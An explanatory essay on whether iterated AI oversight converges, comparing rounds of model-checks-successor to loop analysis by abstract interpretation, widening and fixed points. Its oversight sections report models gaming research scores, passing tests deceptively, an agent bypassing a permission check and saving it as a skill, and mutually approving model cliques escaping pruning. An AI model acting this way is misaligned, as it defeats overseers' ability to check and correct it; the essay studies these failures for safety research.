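# Whether Iterated AI Oversight Converges, and to What

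## How models come to oversee their successors

In iterated oversight, AI models that passed one round of checking help to check the models of the next. Researchers have proposed versions of it since 2014 as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot judge alone. They hope that if each model is only slightly more capable than the one that helps to check it, the checker will be able to manage every step. However, an early mistake, or a blind spot common to every model in the chain, could pass from round to round unnoticed.

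To train a model, developers need a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. In Go, a program can compute the score from the rules. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can provide the signal by demonstrating the task or rating the system's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that neither source covers, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge an attempt. A developer could wait for results, but a new transit system might take ten years to produce any. Developers usually train on something easier to measure instead, which a system can learn to game. For example, a system that learns to raise users' reported satisfaction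 may do so by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

The obvious remedy is to have other models help the person. A model's overseer is whoever or whatever judges it, whether a person, a model or both together. The evaluator is whatever produces the verdict in one round, including any models that assist. People trust a model when they decide to rely on its work or verdicts without checking them independently, and they can be wrong to do so.

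### Three early schemes

Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), posted an early version of this idea in December 2014. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur, who chooses actions by predicting how Hugh would rate them. Hugh may consult Arthur before giving a rating. Arthur's help is itself an action that Hugh could rate, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end. The developer avoids running the whole regress by asking Hugh for ratings only some of the time and training a model on his answers to predict the rest. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, so the early ratings are in effect Hugh's own. They are the seed, the judgement that people trust before any model is used to evaluate another. As Arthur learns, the two of them judge better together, and Arthur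 then learns from the better judgements. Christiano expected this to continue until the limit was the available technology rather than the overseer's ability.

The 2018 paper turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert splits a question into subquestions, hands them to copies of a model X, and combines the answers. X then learns to produce the combined answer directly. As X improves, the team of human and copies produces better answers for X to imitate. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The copies of X in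 the team used a running average of recent versions instead of the latest one, because early trials suggested that this kept training stable. Christiano and colleagues stated plainly that the experiments did not show whether people can split up real problems in the same way.

A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on the predictions. In the recursive version, agent *k* − 1 helps the user evaluate agent *k*. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and the user grades the book with their help. The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually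 easier than producing it, as reviewing a research paper is easier than writing one. It also needs a complete list of things to evaluate, because the new agent may do anything on an aspect that nobody grades. With each step, the user leaves more of the detailed work to systems that have earned trust. The paper left open whether one agent's mistakes grow or shrink in the training of the next.

None of these schemes became a finished method for supervising systems beyond human ability. Researchers now group them as "scalable oversight" and treat them as possible components of larger plans. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, see two gaps: the schemes assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece of a divided task, and they have no good way to combine the verdicts when the pieces of evidence share the same weaknesses.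 How far the approach can go is still disputed. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of that paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing sceptic, spent much of a public debate in August 2026 on this question. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Irving signalled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky said that present human institutions could not align superhuman AI.

### From grading answers to doing the research

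In the newer plan, usually called automated alignment research, models carry out much of the research that a developer uses to decide whether to release the next model, as well as helping to grade. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a numbered series of agents. Agent N and a staff of human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer releases Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

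Agent 0 is the first in the series, so no earlier agent can assess it, and the plan fails if it is scheming. According to a footnote in the paper, assessing Agent N+1 also requires estimating whether its research will be checkable enough to support a sound assessment of Agent N+2. A harmless model can therefore still be unsuitable for the series if its research is too hard to check.

Early in the series, agents run experiments and monitor other models, while people choose the measures and write the assessment. Later, agents invent the measures and increasingly draft the assessment, and the human role becomes more like that of a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. Bowkis and colleagues describe this plan in order to criticise it, arguing that its assessments could look convincing and still contain errors.

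Parts of the plan already work. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modelling paper, is a co-author. The methods were scored from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. But the agents also found ways to game the scoring, and when the team tried one of the best methods in Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

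In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

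That last finding seems to conflict with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which reports that people still play a pivotal part in directing research agents, especially in coming up with ideas. The tasks probably explain the difference. Chen and colleagues asked their agents to raise scores on benchmarks they were given, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to help create a benchmark. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) observes that designing the measure is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and expects it to be automated along with conceptual work, which depends on theory and judgement. This part matters most for iterated oversight because the measures are part of the evaluator. So far, agents have done best where people had already built the evaluator.

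Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve the evaluation methods themselves. Christiano similarly hopes that AI systems will find a way for people to control a superintelligence while AI progress is accelerating. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of achieving that control. The rounds of oversight could also come quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that AI development is itself "increasingly automated".

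### One round as a step

If models improve the evaluator as well as each other, one round of oversight takes a pair and returns a pair. Write Mₙ for the model that people trust in round *n*, Eₙ for the evaluator, and F for everything that happens in the round:

(Mₙ₊₁, Eₙ₊₁) = F(Mₙ, Eₙ)

Each time F runs, the trusted model helps with the research and training that produce new candidates, and the evaluator judges them. A candidate that passes becomes the new trusted model and part of the next evaluator. If every candidate fails, the trusted model and evaluator stay the same. The process starts from the seed (M₀, E₀), and the long-run question is what happens as F runs repeatedly.

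Suppose that every hour a heating and cooling unit closes half the gap between a room's temperature and 20 degrees. A room that starts at 10 degrees goes to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and after ten hours it is within a hundredth of a degree of 20. The temperature converges to 20, meaning that it gets as close to 20 as anyone could ask and stays that close. Twenty degrees is a fixed point, a state that the next step leaves unchanged, because there is no gap left to close.

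A second room that starts at 30 degrees goes to 25 and then 22.5. The two rooms start 20 degrees apart, and are 10 apart after an hour and 5 after two. A step that brings any two states closer by at least a constant factor, here one half, is called a contraction. If the range of possible states has no gaps, repeating a contraction leads to the same fixed point from every start. If a round of oversight were a contraction, early mistakes would fade, as Leike and colleagues hoped they might, but so would the benefit of a careful start.

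Suppose the unit has a fault that switches it off below 5 degrees, and the room then loses half its warmth every hour to the outside air, which is at 0. A room that starts at 6 degrees goes to 13, then 16.5, and on towards 20, while a room that starts at 4 goes to 2, then 1, and on towards 0. There are now two fixed points, 20 and 0, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the process moves to it. Two rooms that start 2 degrees apart end up 20 apart, so the step is no longer a contraction and the outcome depends on the starting temperature.

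Christiano's hopes for alignment have this second shape. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a space of possible interpretations of what people want. In this picture, a system that starts with a wrong interpretation close to the right one will still ask its user what to do and refrain from manipulation, and that behaviour gradually corrects the error. The FAQ then raises the objection that such training may reward a system for only appearing to do what its operator wants. If so, the system could settle elsewhere while appearing to its overseer to have reached the right interpretation.

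Whether a process settles, what it settles on and whether that is safe are separate questions. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low, the room settles just as fast as it would with an accurate one, but at 23 degrees, while the display shows 20. You can't tell from the readings whether 23 degrees does any harm, because that depends on what is in the room.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses the imitation-based form of iterated amplification in terms of fixed points. A model repeatedly trained to imitate a human who can consult it tends towards a fixed point, where it already answers exactly as that human would. Christiano calls this fixed point HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", which is in effect an endless tree of people asking one another questions. The process reaches it only with infinite data, an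 infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Even then, whether HCH is aligned depends on who the people in the tree are and what policy they follow, and Hubinger acknowledges that they might follow a bad one by accident or on purpose.

Settling shows only that the model and the evaluator have stopped changing each other. Suppose an evaluator cannot recognise a certain kind of deception and accepts a model that deceives in that way. The model then joins the evaluator but adds no ability to catch that deception, so the next round changes nothing. An evaluator that rejects every candidate has also settled, which is harmless but useless. While developers keep building stronger models, the pair will keep changing, but some property of it may settle, such as the share of unsafe candidates that the evaluator would accept.

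Iterated oversight can be safe without converging. Leike and colleagues compared their scheme to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned and every round preserves alignment, then every agent in the series is aligned.

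## How abstract interpretation proves facts about loops

Computer scientists use the same kind of induction to prove that a loop in a program never does anything forbidden. They look for an invariant, a property that holds when the loop starts and that every pass preserves. If the invariant rules out the forbidden behaviour, the loop is safe however long it runs. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, is a theory of how a computer can find invariants. The computer works with a simplified description of what the loop does, and the theory specifies when conclusions about the description also hold for the loop.

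Some simplification is unavoidable, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. Cousot and Cousot conclude in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks* that automatic answers to such questions can only be partial or approximate. The theory therefore controls which kind of error an analysis can make. An analysis is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. It may still reject safe programs, and much of the practical work is in reducing how many it rejects.

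Suppose a loop has one variable, x, that starts between 0 and 1. Each pass replaces x with 0.5x + 1, and the loop is safe if x never exceeds 3. A starting value of 1 goes to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. Each pass halves the distance to 2, so x stays below 2 and the loop is safe. A person can see this easily, but an analyser needs a procedure that also works on loops nobody has analysed.

### Sets of values and fixed points

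Since x may start anywhere from 0 to 1, the analyser has to follow sets of values. Write [0, 1] for all the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, and step(X) for the values that one pass can produce from the values in a set X. The function F, which stood for a round of oversight earlier, now takes a set of numbers through one pass and puts the starting values back in:

F(X) = [0, 1] ∪ step(X)

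Inclusion puts sets in a partial order. For example, [0, 1] lies inside [0, 2], but neither [0, 1] nor [3, 4] lies inside the other. Any two sets have a smallest set that contains both, their union, and a largest set that lies inside both, their intersection. A partial order with these two features is a lattice, and the two operations are called join and meet. A lattice is complete if every collection of its members, even an infinite one, has a join and a meet. Sets of numbers form a complete lattice.

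F is also monotone, meaning that adding values to X never removes any from F(X). Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that a monotone function from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point. The result is also named after Bronisław Knaster, because he and Tarski had proved in 1927 that a fixed point exists in the case of sets.

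The proof for the least fixed point uses closed sets. A set X is closed if F(X) lies inside X, which means that X contains every starting value and no pass through the loop leads out of it. The set of all numbers is closed, so at least one closed set exists. Let L be the intersection of all closed sets.

- L lies inside every closed set X, so F(L) lies inside F(X), which lies inside X. Since F(L) is inside every closed set, it is inside their intersection, L. So L is itself closed.
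- Applying F to both sides, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L). So F(L) is closed too, and L, which lies inside every closed set, lies inside F(L).

L and F(L) therefore contain each other, so they are equal and L is a fixed point. Every other fixed point is closed and so contains L.

For a loop, the least fixed point is the set of values that x can reach. A value is reachable if it is a starting value or if one pass produces it from a reachable value, so the reachable values form a fixed point. Any other fixed point contains the starting values, the values one pass produces from them, and so on, until it includes every reachable value. In the example, the reachable values run from 0 up to, but not including, 2.

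F also has larger fixed points, the greatest of which is the set of all numbers. The number 100 belongs to it because a pass takes 198 to 100, and 198 belongs because a pass takes 394 to 198. Every number in the set is the result of a pass on another number in the set, but tracing 100 back this way never reaches a starting value. The step 0.5x + 1 is a contraction on single numbers and has 2 as its only fixed point, but F has many fixed points among sets, and most of them contain values that the loop can never produce.

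One way to find the least fixed point is to start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, proved that this kind of iteration reaches the fixed points that Tarski had shown to exist, although the sequence may need to be infinitely long. Here it gives [0, 1], then [0, 1.5], then [0, 1.75]. The upper bounds approach 2 but never reach it, so an analyser that iterated until they stopped changing would never finish. It cannot stop early either, because [0, 1.75] leaves out 1.8, which x can reach.

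A safety proof can use any closed set that stays within the safety limit, not just the least fixed point, because every closed set contains the least fixed point. The set [0, 3] is one such set. A pass turns it into [1, 2.5], and putting the starting values back gives [0, 2.5], which lies inside [0, 3]. This proves that x never exceeds 3. The analyser must find such a set without a person guessing it.

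### Sound descriptions

A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite set, so an analyser uses a limited stock of descriptions, known as an abstract domain. Intervals are a common choice because each needs only two numbers. Two functions connect the descriptions to the sets:

- Concretization, written γ, takes a description to the set of values it covers.
- Abstraction, written α, takes a set to the most precise description that covers it.

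The abstraction of the set {0, 0.5, 3} is the interval [0, 3], and the concretization of that interval includes 2, which was not in the original set. Descriptions are ordered by precision, with more precise ones below less precise ones. Abstraction (α) and concretization (γ) form a Galois connection if, for every set X and description A, α(X) is at or below A exactly when X is contained in γ(A).

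Some domains have no most precise description for certain sets. A polygon drawn around a circle can always be made tighter by adding sides, so no polygon is the best one. Cousot and Cousot make the same point with a sphere and polyhedra. Concretization alone is enough for soundness, however, and Rival (2026), in *Abstract Interpretation*, builds an analyser in that way. Write F♯ for the analyser's version of F, which turns one description into another. It is sound if, for every description A,

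F(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F♯(A))

The new description F♯(A) must cover the starting values and every value that one pass of the real loop can produce from the values A covers. It may cover more. In the example, F♯([a, b]) is the smallest interval that contains both [0, 1] and [0.5a + 1, 0.5b + 1].

Now suppose the analyser finds a description A for which F♯(A) lies within A. Then

F(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F♯(A)) ⊆ γ(A)

so γ(A) is a closed set, and it contains every reachable value. The analyser has compared two descriptions and learned something about every possible run of the loop. A need not be a fixed point. Miné, in *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, observes that insisting on one could be too restrictive.

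The resulting description is an over-approximation, meaning it includes everything that can happen and perhaps more. The loosest one covers all values. Cousot and Cousot treat it as the answer "I don't know", which is always sound but not useful.

Soundness also depends on F describing the program correctly. Over the real numbers x never reaches 2, but in standard double-precision arithmetic an x that starts at 1 becomes exactly 2 on the 53rd pass, because the true result lies between 2 and the largest storable number below it, and the machine rounds up. An analyser that assumed exact arithmetic could "prove" that x stays below 2 and be wrong. Astrée, an analyser for the C programs that control aircraft, accounts for rounding. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes how it rounds each bound in the safe direction and adds the program's own rounding errors.

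### Making the analysis stop

The bounds still climb forever, because F♯ on intervals produces the same endless sequence as F did on sets. The Cousots solved this with widening, an operation that makes the analysis stop by jumping to a looser description. A widening takes the old and new descriptions and returns one that covers both. Any sequence built by repeated widening must also stop changing after finitely many steps.

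The plain widening for intervals keeps a bound that has not moved outwards and replaces one that has with infinity. In the example, the first pass takes [0, 1] to [0, 1.5]. Only the upper bound has moved, so the widened interval is [0, ∞), every number from 0 upwards. Another pass gives [0, ∞) again, so the description is closed and the analysis stops. But [0, ∞) includes numbers above 3, so the analyser warns that the loop may be unsafe. This false alarm comes from precision loss, the gap between a sound description and the truth.

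In some loops the analyser can recover from the jump by running further passes. Dillig's *Abstract Interpretation* gives a loop in which x starts at 1 and each pass sets it to 2. Widening gives [1, ∞), but a further pass produces only the value 2, and adding the starting value gives [1, 2]. In this second phase, called narrowing, the analyser repeats the abstract step and moves to a tighter description that still covers the result of the pass. Narrowing works in Dillig's loop because each pass discards the old value of x. In the loop with 0.5x + 1, the new value depends on the old one, and half of infinity is still infinity, so [0, ∞) is a fixed point and further passes cannot tighten it.

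After widening, further passes sometimes recover only one of the two bounds. Rival analyses a loop in which a whole number x starts at 0, increases by 1 while it is below 10,000, and otherwise changes sign. The true range is −10,000 to 10,000, but after two widenings the analysis has no bound in either direction. One more pass restores the upper bound of 10,000, because the loop tests for it. Further passes never restore the lower bound, because if x can be arbitrarily negative, so can x + 1.

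*Taking out the Toxic Trash* (2025) reports the same problem in programs whose threads share variables. In one example, the analysis gives a range of −∞ to 10 for a variable that stays between −10 and 10, because one thread that reads the value and writes it back never checks its lower limit. The paper's solution is to widen less often, using an ordinary join where possible. This keeps the precise range in the example, but with some widening operators the analyser is no longer guaranteed to make only finitely many updates.

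Astrée uses another remedy, which is to widen in stages. Its developers give it a finite list of thresholds, and a bound that moves jumps to the next threshold instead of going straight to infinity. Suppose that in the example the next threshold above 1.5 is 5:

1. The first pass takes [0, 1] to [0, 1.5], and widening raises the upper bound to 5.
2. A pass from [0, 5] gives [0, 3.5]. This lies inside [0, 5], so [0, 5] is closed and covers every reachable value. It does not yet prove safety, because 5 is above the limit of 3.
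3. The analyser narrows to [0, 3.5], the result of that pass.
4. A second narrowing pass gives [0, 2.75], which is within the limit. The loop is safe.

The usual narrowing for intervals replaces only infinite bounds, so it would have kept the 5. Here the analyser accepts each new result and stops after a fixed number of passes. This is sound wherever it stops. The interval [0, 5] contains every reachable value, so a sound pass from it covers the starting values and everything the reachable values lead to, which together make up all the reachable values. The upper bounds 5, 3.5 and 2.75 are therefore all valid, and further passes would keep lowering the bound towards 2 without reaching it. The rising bounds 1, 1.5 and 1.75 also approach 2 without reaching it, but an analyser that stopped at one of them would miss some reachable values.

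The thresholds only have to be large enough. A threshold of 1.8 would fail, because a pass through the loop takes 1.8 to 1.9, and the analyser would try the next one. Any threshold of 2 or more gives an interval that a pass cannot leave. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* proves that any large enough threshold also works for every assignment that multiplies x by a constant that is at least 0 and less than 1, then adds another constant. Astrée's thresholds grow by a constant factor, so a short list covers a wide range. Their spacing mattered little at first, but once the developers had removed most other causes of imprecision, they had to space the thresholds more closely to remove some of the remaining false alarms.

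Thresholds can still fail when two variables depend on each other. In one of the Astrée paper's examples, each pass computes x from y and then y from x. Substituting one formula into the other gives a single loop that settles, much like 0.5x + 1. But if the analyser widens both variables on every pass, raising y to a threshold pushes x past its own threshold, and raising x then pushes y past the next one. This repeats until neither variable has a bound. Astrée avoids this by using plain joins for a set number of passes and then delaying widening whenever a variable has just become stable.

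### Two ways to lose precision

Some false alarms come from the descriptions themselves. Suppose the program copies x into y before the loop begins. Both variables then lie in [0, 1], and x − y is 0. An interval analysis stores a separate range for each variable and cannot record that they are equal. It must therefore allow for x = 0 with y = 1, and the reverse, so it puts x − y in [−1, 1]. Better widening would not help, because no pair of intervals expresses y = x.

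Interval calculations can also overestimate the range of an expression with a single variable. If x lies in [0, 1] and a program computes x − 0.2x, the interval calculation subtracts [0, 0.2] from [0, 1] and gets [−0.2, 1], because it treats the two copies of x as if they could differ. The true range is [0, 0.8]. Astrée avoids this by simplifying the expression to 0.8x before it evaluates the range.

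The general remedy is a relational domain, whose descriptions link variables to one another. Octagons, for instance, record limits on the sum and difference of two variables, which is enough to express y = x. Relational domains are slower, with analysis time that grows with the cube of the number of variables for octagons and can grow exponentially for the more precise polyhedra. Astrée therefore applies octagons only to small groups of variables. On one program it created 2,600 such groups, averaging four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result.

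Aircraft control software uses digital filters that compute each value from the previous two. Even with octagons, the analyser could find no bounds for the variables in these filters. The developers studied typical examples by hand and found that the closed sets were ellipses, so they added a domain of ellipses. This and other refinements cut the number of false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines from 1,200 to 11. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), the developers eventually removed every false alarm on a family of Airbus programs of up to a million lines by fitting the analyser to that family. Astrée still cannot analyse most C programs both precisely and efficiently.

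Widening causes other false alarms, and these are harder to predict because a more precise starting interval can give a less precise result. Suppose a pass produces [0, 2]. If the old interval was [0, 1], the upper bound has moved, so plain widening gives [0, ∞). If the old interval was [0, 2], neither bound has moved, so the interval stays at [0, 2].

In *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, Monniaux (2022) describes a loop with a counter that rises to 42 and then returns to 0. If the analyser is given exactly 0 as the starting value, the upper bound rises, the analyser widens the interval to [0, ∞), and it cannot show from that interval that the counter stays below 1,000. If it is given only a starting range of 0 to 42, the first pass leaves the range unchanged, which proves that the counter stays below 1,000. Monniaux remarks that this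 may surprise users, who would expect more precise information to help.

Cousot (2015), in *Abstracting Induction by Extrapolation and Interpolation*, proved that this is a general feature of widening and that no better design can remove it. Write X ∇ Y for the result of widening an old description X with a new one Y, and suppose that the widening meets three conditions:

- The result always covers Y.
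- If Y adds nothing to X, the result is X, so the analysis stops once it has found a closed set.
- Repeated widening always comes to a halt.

Such a widening cannot be increasing in its first argument, X, so making X larger sometimes gives a result that does not cover the result from the smaller X.

To see why, suppose the widening were increasing, and take any X that lies inside Y. Then X ∇ Y would lie inside Y ∇ Y, which is Y by the second condition. By the first condition X ∇ Y also covers Y, so X ∇ Y would equal Y, and the widening would only copy the newest description. When the descriptions keep growing for ever, as they do in the loop with 0.5x + 1, the analysis would never halt, which contradicts the third condition. This argument depends on the second condition. A widening that always jumps to "any value" is increasing and halts at once, but it violates the second condition and so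 discards any closed set that the analyser has already found.

This result matters for nested loops, because one pass of the outer loop includes a complete analysis of the inner loop, with widening, so F♯ for the outer loop may not be monotone. The analysis is still sound, because the argument about closed sets requires F to be monotone, but not F♯. However, a more precise starting description, or a more refined domain, is no longer guaranteed to give a more precise answer.

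F is monotone for any loop, since each value goes through the pass independently of the others. Some other processes are not monotone. A speculative program analysis, for example, begins by assuming convenient facts about a program and then checks them. The more it assumes, the more precise it becomes, and the more of its own assumptions it can disprove. If it drops those assumptions, it may lose the precision it needed to disprove them. *Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes* (2026) points out that existing methods rely heavily on monotonicity, both to converge and to be sound, and proves a new soundness theorem for processes without it. So anyone who wants to apply the theory to another repeated process, such as iterated oversight, has to check first whether its step is monotone.

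### Testing

Testing, by contrast, gives an under-approximation of the reachable values, a description that includes only values the loop can produce but may miss some. A tester runs the loop from a few starting values and records what happens, which leaves out most of the other reachable values. If x exceeds 3 in a test, the fault is real, but if it never does, the fault may still occur in a run that nobody tried.

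Suppose the loop has a bug that sets x to 4 whenever a pass begins with x at exactly 1.3. In tests that start from 0, 0.5 and 1, x never equals 1.3 and stays below 2, however many passes they run. In a test that starts from 0.6, x reaches 1.3 after one pass.

Checking every starting value for a limited number of passes is also an under-approximation. ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, follows each loop for two passes and treats any later pass as impossible. Cousot notes that this is unsound for proving invariants. On the original loop without the bug, this method would find no value above 1.75 and wrongly confirm that x never exceeds 1.8. An x that starts at 1 reaches 1.875 on the third pass.

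An interval analysis of the loop with the bug must include the jump to 4, because 1.3 lies inside [0, 1.5] and a sound step has to cover the loop's result at that value. The tightest closed interval is now [0, 4], so the analyser raises an alarm. This alarm looks like the false one that plain widening raised for the correct loop, but a developer can confirm that it is real by running the program from 0.6.

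## Iterated oversight analysed as a loop

A round of oversight resembles one pass through a program's loop. No published work appears to have applied abstract interpretation to iterated oversight, so this section's mapping and worked examples are original analysis based on the standard theory.

The loop body is one full round, and the state is the pair of trusted model and evaluator. One pair can lead to many others, because training is partly random and developers make choices. The reachable states are all the pairs that some series of rounds could produce from the seed. A claim about every generation, such as "no trusted model ever deceives its overseer", is a claim about all of these pairs. A developer could prove it with an invariant, which here would be a set of pairs that contains the seed, that no round leads out of, and in which every model is honest.

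*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest published formalism. In each round, an updater proposes changes, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the chosen change produces the next state. The state includes the model's parameters, the computing system it runs on, and stored memories, skills, tools and workflows. In the paper's example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and earns a high score. A model trained on the resulting workflows may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the original skill will not remove the shortcut from that model.

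A proof that tracked only the model's weights and the evaluator's instructions would miss this route. Like a program analysis that ignores rounding, it would describe a slightly different loop from the one that runs. M and E therefore have to cover everything that one round passes to the next, including any training data that earlier models wrote.

The invariant must also hold when the round itself changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that constraints verified for one evaluator may fail once someone revises that evaluator. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) reviews formal guarantees for some structured kinds of update, but none that cover arbitrary revisions of the improvement procedure. In one structured case, a system revises its models of the world along with its control rules and their proofs, and discards any model found to be inconsistent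 during operation. The safety result holds only if an accurate model is among the candidates.

### Which way an evaluator may err

A model is safe if everything it can do lies within the set of safe behaviours. An evaluator has only a description of what the model does and its own idea of what is acceptable, and it passes the model if the whole description is acceptable. A pass guarantees safety when

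actual behaviour ⊆ description ⊆ accepted behaviour ⊆ safe behaviour

The evaluator checks the middle inclusion, and its soundness depends on the other two. Its description of the model must include every behaviour the model can show, though it may include others, and the evaluator must accept nothing unsafe. Cousot (2007) gives the corresponding rule for proving that a program meets its specification.

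Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $100 on office supplies without asking. The agent never spends more than $80. An evaluator that can prove the agent never spends more than $95 correctly passes it, but one that can only prove a limit of $150 rejects it, which is a false alarm caused by precision loss.

A second agent spends $500 whenever a supplier's web page contains a certain phrase. An evaluator that never uses that phrase in its tests sees purchases of up to $60 and passes the agent. This evaluator is unsound because its description of the agent leaves out the $500 purchases. Another evaluator gives a sound description, correctly proving that the agent never spends more than $500, but it also passes the agent because its standard has become too loose over several rounds and now allows purchases of up to $600.

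Most evaluation of AI models is testing, which covers only some of a model's possible behaviours. Cousot makes this point about testing programs in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*. Which behaviours go untested depends on the tester when the subject is an ordinary program, but may also depend on the model when it is an AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a misaligned model may behave as its testers expect in order to pass, so its behaviour can't show conclusively that it is aligned. More tests of the same kind would not fix this. The paper says that studying a model's internal workings could in theory avoid the problem, since the algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ. But it also says that "enumerative safety", which would require a full inventory of those workings, is probably out of reach with current techniques.

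The accepted set can also go wrong, because models that passed earlier help to define it. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots. A check can also become unreliable when the systems it judges change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, cites a saved verifier that was wrong on 91% of the later attempts it passed. The paper recommends that no component that can change should both propose a change and judge it.

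### Models that vouch for one another

So far the state has been a single model with its evaluator. In practice a developer may trust several models at once and let each of them vouch for others. Take five models with these approvals:

- Humans have checked a, so a is always trusted.
- a has approved b.
- a and b have both approved c, which needs both approvals.
- d and e have approved each other, and nobody else has approved either.

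V(T) is the set of models that have the backing they need when the models in T are trusted. V is monotone, since trusting more models never takes backing away from any model. Applying V repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {a}, then {a, b}, then {a, b, c}. Applying V again changes nothing, so {a, b, c} is the least fixed point.

The process can also start with all five models trusted and remove any that lack backing. Model a stays because the humans' check supports it, b and c stay because they have the approvals they need, and d and e stay because they approve each other. No model is removed, so the set of all five is the greatest fixed point of the same rule.

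Suppose a, b and c are safe, and d and e are not. The set {a, b, c} is closed under V, so if a developer starts from the seed and extends trust step by step, d and e never become trusted. If the developer instead starts by trusting every model and prunes, d and e stay trusted permanently. The step rule and the approvals are the same in both cases, so whether the process is sound depends here on the starting set.

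The two directions correspond to two standard proof methods, induction and coinduction, which *Mutual Coinduction* (2019) presents together. Induction is the method used in the proofs about loops. Coinduction shows that if every member of a set gets its backing from within the set, the whole set lies inside the greatest fixed point. The set {d, e} meets this condition. So does any clique of models that approve one another, which means the clique survives pruning regardless of its size or what its members do.

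A developer can get this result without trusting everyone at the start. If someone admits d and e together by mistake, the trusted set grows from {a, d, e} to {a, b, d, e} and then to all five. Withdrawing the original endorsement afterwards would make no difference, because d and e no longer depend on it. A company could end up in this position if it used many models to review one another's work and removed a model only when its reviewers rejected it.

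One remedy is to forbid loops of approval. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a system for establishing digital identity, does this cryptographically. Each vouch contains a fingerprint computed from the finished token it vouches for, so it can only refer to something that already exists. Two tokens can't vouch for each other unless someone breaks the fingerprint function. If approvals among AI models could only run from older models to newer ones, d might approve e, but not the reverse. Pruning would then remove d, which has no backing, and then e. Both directions would end at {a, b, c}, because V has only one fixed point when there are finitely many models and no loops.

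This remedy would not help if *a* wrongly approved *d*. It would also rule out some of what developers want from automated research, such as having newer models re-examine older ones or improve the tests that older models passed.

### Systems that consult themselves

HCH, the endless tree of people asking one another questions, can contain the same kind of loop. Suppose someone asks whether a plan is safe, and each person in the tree repeats the answer of the next. The answers are consistent if everyone says yes and also if everyone says no, so both are fixed points, even though nobody has assessed the plan.

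Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that unlimited self-consultation allows strange fixed points of this sort, some of which could be malign. Demski suggests giving each question a limited budget of further questions, or a chance of stopping at every level. With a budget of ten levels, the tenth person has nobody to ask and has to think about the plan. If the chain has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each level, only about one chain in 200 gets past 50 levels. Either way, the answer has to start from somebody's own judgement, just as trust in b and c starts from the humans' check of a.

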